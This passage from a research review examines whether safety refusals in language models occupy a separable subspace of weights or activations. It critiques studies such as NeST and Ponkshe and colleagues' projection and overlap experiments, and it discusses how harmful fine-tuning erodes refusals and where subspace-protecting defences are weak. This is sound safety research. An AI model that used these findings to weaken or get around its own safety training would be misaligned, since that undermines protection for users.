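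These results don't show whether the differences between regions affect behaviour. Li and colleagues describe their work as a check on consistency and leave the link between overlap and safety for later research. One could test this directly by removing the region found with cybercrime requests and counting how many cybercrime and drug requests the model still refuses. If refusals of both kinds fell equally, the two regions would be interchangeable in practice, even if they had few weights in common. This is plausible because, in the compression experiments, very different random subsets of an update can produce the same behaviour.

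### NeST and the higher overlap of pairs

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) report much more stable results. They record how strongly each MLP unit responds to a prompt and train a simple classifier on these responses to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then select the units whose classifier weight is more than three standard deviations above the layer's average. To check stability, they repeat the selection with a different random seed, and separately with a different set of harmful prompts. Over ten models, the average IoU between the two selections is 77% across seeds and 90% across datasets.

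The difference from Li and colleagues' figures comes partly from comparing two regions instead of ten. If ten regions shared one core and did not otherwise overlap, a pairwise IoU of 90% would correspond to a ten-way IoU of about 65%, and a pairwise IoU of 77% to about 40%. The 40% figure is within SNIP's range.

The dataset comparison was also easier because Behrouzi and colleagues changed the harmful prompts but kept the harmless ones, so half of the classifier's training data was the same in both runs. The harmless prompts were academic reasoning questions, which differ from plain harmful requests in topic and style as well as in harm. A unit that responds to practical how-to questions, for example, could help the classifier in both runs.

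Oddly, changing the seed also altered the selection more than changing the harmful dataset did in nine of the ten models. In Qwen2.5-14B, the overlap was 67% across seeds and 93% across datasets. If the classifier starts from random weights and keeps some trace of them, two runs with the same seed will tend to select the same units whatever the data. The dataset comparison held the rest of the classifier's setup fixed. If that included the seed, part of the 90% overlap could come from the shared seed, and changing the seed and the dataset together would show how much.

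Behrouzi and colleagues trained only the selected units, with one shared adjustment for each group of similar units, and average compliance with jailbreaks fell from 44.5% to 1.1%. The selected units are therefore at least a good place to add safety training, but this doesn't show that the original model's refusals depended on them. Adewuyi and colleagues' results with random weights also suggest that training an equal number of randomly chosen units might work surprisingly well, though those results come from other tasks.

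### Stable neurons with more than one role

A region can be stable without being specific to safety. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) summarizes work by Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that intervening on about 5% of a model's neurons restored 90% of its safety behaviour, and that repeated random trials led to similar sets of neurons. But these safety neurons overlapped significantly with the neurons for helpfulness, although the two behaviours activated them in different patterns.

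*NeuronTune* (2025) similarly concludes that safety and utility roles are "not fully separable", but from a much smaller overlap. It compares safety and utility neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 2,000 of each in its main analysis, and finds 64 to 104 in both sets, depending on the cutoffs. If the neurons are MLP units, of which this model has about 459,000, two random sets of 2,000 would share about nine. The overlap is well above chance, but with sets of about 2,000, around 95% of the safety neurons are not utility neurons. The result could equally support the view that the roles are mostly separate. To settle the question, someone would need to test what happens when only the unshared neurons are changed.

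### Do the strong alignment directions serve only safety?

Ponkshe and colleagues tested specificity through training instead of removal, in the projection experiment from the first section. They ran it on five pairs of base and aligned models from the Llama and Qwen families, fine-tuning on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. The candidate safety subspace for each weight matrix was the k strongest output directions of its alignment update:

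kept update = UₖUₖᵀ × (fine-tuning update)

The columns of Uₖ are the k chosen directions. If these directions are specific to safety, they should contain much of the harmful update and little of the mathematical one. As controls, Ponkshe and colleagues used k random directions, drawn either from the alignment update's singular directions or from a random matrix.

Half of the directions held about half of the energy, whether the update was useful or harmful and whether the directions were strong or random. Energy therefore did not distinguish the updates, although their behaviour differed. The table compares the strongest half of the directions with a random half from a random matrix. Accuracy is on GSM8K, and GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

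| Model | Accuracy before and after full training | Strongest half | Random half | Harmfulness before and after full training | Strongest half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 22% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |
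| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |

The strong directions had the larger effect in every comparison, so Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that they strengthen whatever the model is learning. Changes in general ability or over-refusal don't seem to explain the result, because in the two models they checked, scores on a general knowledge test barely moved and refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 3% and 6%.

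They describe the effect as equal for both kinds of training, but in the table the advantage of the strongest directions is about twice as large for harmful training as for mathematics. On average, the strongest half of the directions recovered 47% of the gain in mathematics and 54% of the gain in harmfulness, compared with 35% and 30% for the random half. Only Llama-3.2-1B showed no such difference between the kinds of training. In Llama-2-7B, the two halves differed by one point in accuracy and by almost half a point on the five-point harmfulness scale.

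This could mean that the strong alignment directions matter somewhat more for safety than for mathematics. The evidence is weak because accuracy and a five-point rating are hard to compare, and most of the differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. The pattern was also less consistent when Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. With that mixture, keeping the strongest half made the three Qwen models more harmful than keeping a random half did, but it made no difference in Llama-2-7B and made Llama-3.2-1B less harmful.

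They also used the mixed training to test a possible defence, which was to delete the strong directions from the mixed update. If the harmful part of the update lay in those directions, deleting them should make the model safer without much loss of mathematical accuracy. Compared with deleting random directions, it reduced accuracy faster and harmfulness at about the same rate, so deleting the candidate safety subspace was the worse filter.

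An aligned model's update also reflects everything else the developer trained it to do, so Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the tests with updates from safety training alone. They fine-tuned two base models on safe answers and got similar results. But this training made the models only slightly safer, so the updates are a poor place to look for a safety subspace. Harmfulness fell from 4.13 to 3.41 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 4.27 to 3.54 in Llama-2-7B, compared with 1.74 for the official Llama-2 chat model. They report the same pattern for another version of Llama-3.2-1B that they trained with DPO on safety preferences.

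### Subspace overlap and its chance value

The strongest alignment directions are only one candidate for a safety subspace, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with each other. They reasoned that alignment increases safety and harmful fine-tuning reduces it, so if safety had its own subspace, these two updates should have more in common with each other than either has with a mathematics update.

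They used the subspace overlap from Altaf's comparisons, but instead of always keeping 16 output directions, they kept as many as it took to hold a chosen share of the energy. If that takes kₐ directions for one update and k_b for the other, then

overlap = ‖QₐᵀQ_b‖² / min(kₐ, k_b)

where the columns of Qₐ and Q_b are the directions kept. The overlap is 1 if the larger subspace contains the smaller. For random subspaces of a d-dimensional space, each of the kₐk_b squared products averages 1/d, so the expected overlap is

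(kₐ × k_b / d) / min(kₐ, k_b) = max(kₐ, k_b) / d

This chance value can be large. In Altaf's instruction-tuning update of Qwen, 54% of the directions held 90% of the energy. Two unrelated updates like this one would overlap by about 0.54, so a measured overlap of 0.6 would be only slightly above chance. An overlap is therefore hard to interpret without the energy share and the number of directions used to compute it.

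All three pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the overlap between alignment and harmful fine-tuning was not the largest in any layer of any of the five models. In the main comparison, the harmful and mathematics updates overlapped most. With the separately safety-trained models, the safety and mathematics updates overlapped most. Ponkshe and colleagues take this as evidence of a general learning subspace that training uses regardless of content.

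The training setup could also explain the main result. The harmful and mathematics updates started from the same aligned model and used the same optimizer settings, while the alignment update came from the developer's much longer training on different data. Altaf found that even runs on unrelated data had overlaps several times the chance value, so similar training may produce similar directions. This explanation works less well for the safety-trained models, because Ponkshe and colleagues used the same settings for all their runs. Comparing a mathematics-like update from a different developer in the same way would help separate the effects of content and setup.

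They also looked for a safety subspace in activations, using 5,000 prompts from each of two collections of harmful prompts and one of mathematics problems. The subspaces for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics subspace. This test is likely to miss a small difference. Suppose activations on mathematics prompts vary along 500 directions, and activations on harmful prompts vary along the same 500 plus one more. The larger subspace contains the smaller, so the overlap is 1, even if the extra direction determines whether the model refuses.

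### What a failed search can rule out

Ponkshe and colleagues found no linear subspace specific to safety. Their experiments are strong evidence against using the top directions of an alignment update as a safety filter, as several defences do. The results don't rule out a safety-specific subspace, because the researchers tested a limited set of candidates.

The weight-space candidates that Ponkshe and colleagues tested all consisted of strong directions, but a direction with little energy can still control a behaviour. They did not test the kind of candidate used in Wei and colleagues' cleanest ablation, which removed directions that were important for refusals but lay outside the main utility directions. The two results therefore don't contradict each other. Strong alignment directions can serve many purposes while a smaller set, chosen to exclude utility, matters mostly for refusal.

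The projection also restricts which outputs an update can change, but not which inputs trigger the change. A component that responded only to harmful requests would be specific to safety, yet the projection would treat it as general-purpose if it wrote to the same output directions the model uses for mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that their study also excludes non-linear structure.

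They also address the refusal direction, which seems to contradict their conclusion because removing it from a model's activations stops most refusals. They accept that researchers can use such directions to control a particular model at particular layers. But they doubt the stronger claim that safety occupies a stable subspace that survives further training and can be edited without affecting other abilities. Successfully ablating a direction in one checkpoint supports only the first claim, while defences that protect a fixed subspace during fine-tuning rely on the stronger one.

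### Evidence for separable components

Kim and colleagues respond most directly to the entanglement that Ponkshe and colleagues found. They argue that separability depends on the coordinates and that a better basis reduces the entanglement. Their method freezes combinations of weights along the main input directions of refusals. To test their argument, they used 256 safety examples and 256 GSM8K problems that they had not used to build the basis. For each kind of text, they measured how much of the input energy lay along the protected directions when they froze 10% of the entries.

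| Coordinates | Safety text | Mathematics text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 32.1% | 28.7% | 1.12 |
| Rotated basis | 53.0% | 35.9% | 1.48 |

The rotated basis is more selective, but more than a third of the mathematics energy still lies along protected directions. The ratio of 1.48 may also have little to do with safety, because any basis built from one kind of text will probably cover similar text better than it covers mathematics problems. Building a basis from harmless conversations would show how much of the ratio comes from this similarity between texts.

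GuardSpace also works on the input side by restricting fine-tuning to changes that have little effect on the model's responses to harmful prompts. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that a model fine-tuned with this restriction had a harmful score of 3.6% and a task accuracy of 28.0%. Without it, the harmful score was 52.0% and accuracy was almost the same, at 28.6%. The model could therefore learn the task without losing its refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the view that protecting safety must reduce learning by a similar amount.

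This is good evidence that the two kinds of training are separable in practice, at least for that task, but the result doesn't require a safety region in the weights. The restriction protects the model's response to a certain kind of input. It could work even if that response depended on weights throughout the network, as long as the new task's inputs were different enough.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) offers evidence that safety directions are more stable than lists of safety weights. It finds that the loss gradient on refusals, which gives the direction in weight space that would make them more likely, lies in nearly the same low-rank subspace for different examples. The gradient from a single general refusal example was enough to approximate that of a whole batch.

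Part of this result follows from how gradients work. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one term per token, so an example with 50 tokens gives a gradient of rank 50 at most, whatever its subject. Refusals also tend to use the same few phrases, which would make their gradients similar even if the model had no separate safety mechanism. Comparing refusal gradients with those from another stock reply, such as a polite greeting, would show whether the subspace is related to harm.

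*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why searches in the original space might fail. It uses sparse autoencoders, which represent each of a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The paper assumes that activations are sums of meaningful directions plus noise, and that there are more directions than dimensions, so the directions interfere with one another. Under this assumption, it proves that searching among the features the autoencoder separates can recover the safety subspace with arbitrarily small error, while searching the original space directly always leaves some error.

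If the model is right, Ponkshe and colleagues could have missed a real subspace because they searched in the wrong space. But the proof defines the safety subspace as the span of a fixed set of safety-relevant features, so it assumes such a set exists. Like Zhou and colleagues' proof for LSSF, the proof is not evidence that safety is separate from other abilities in a real model.
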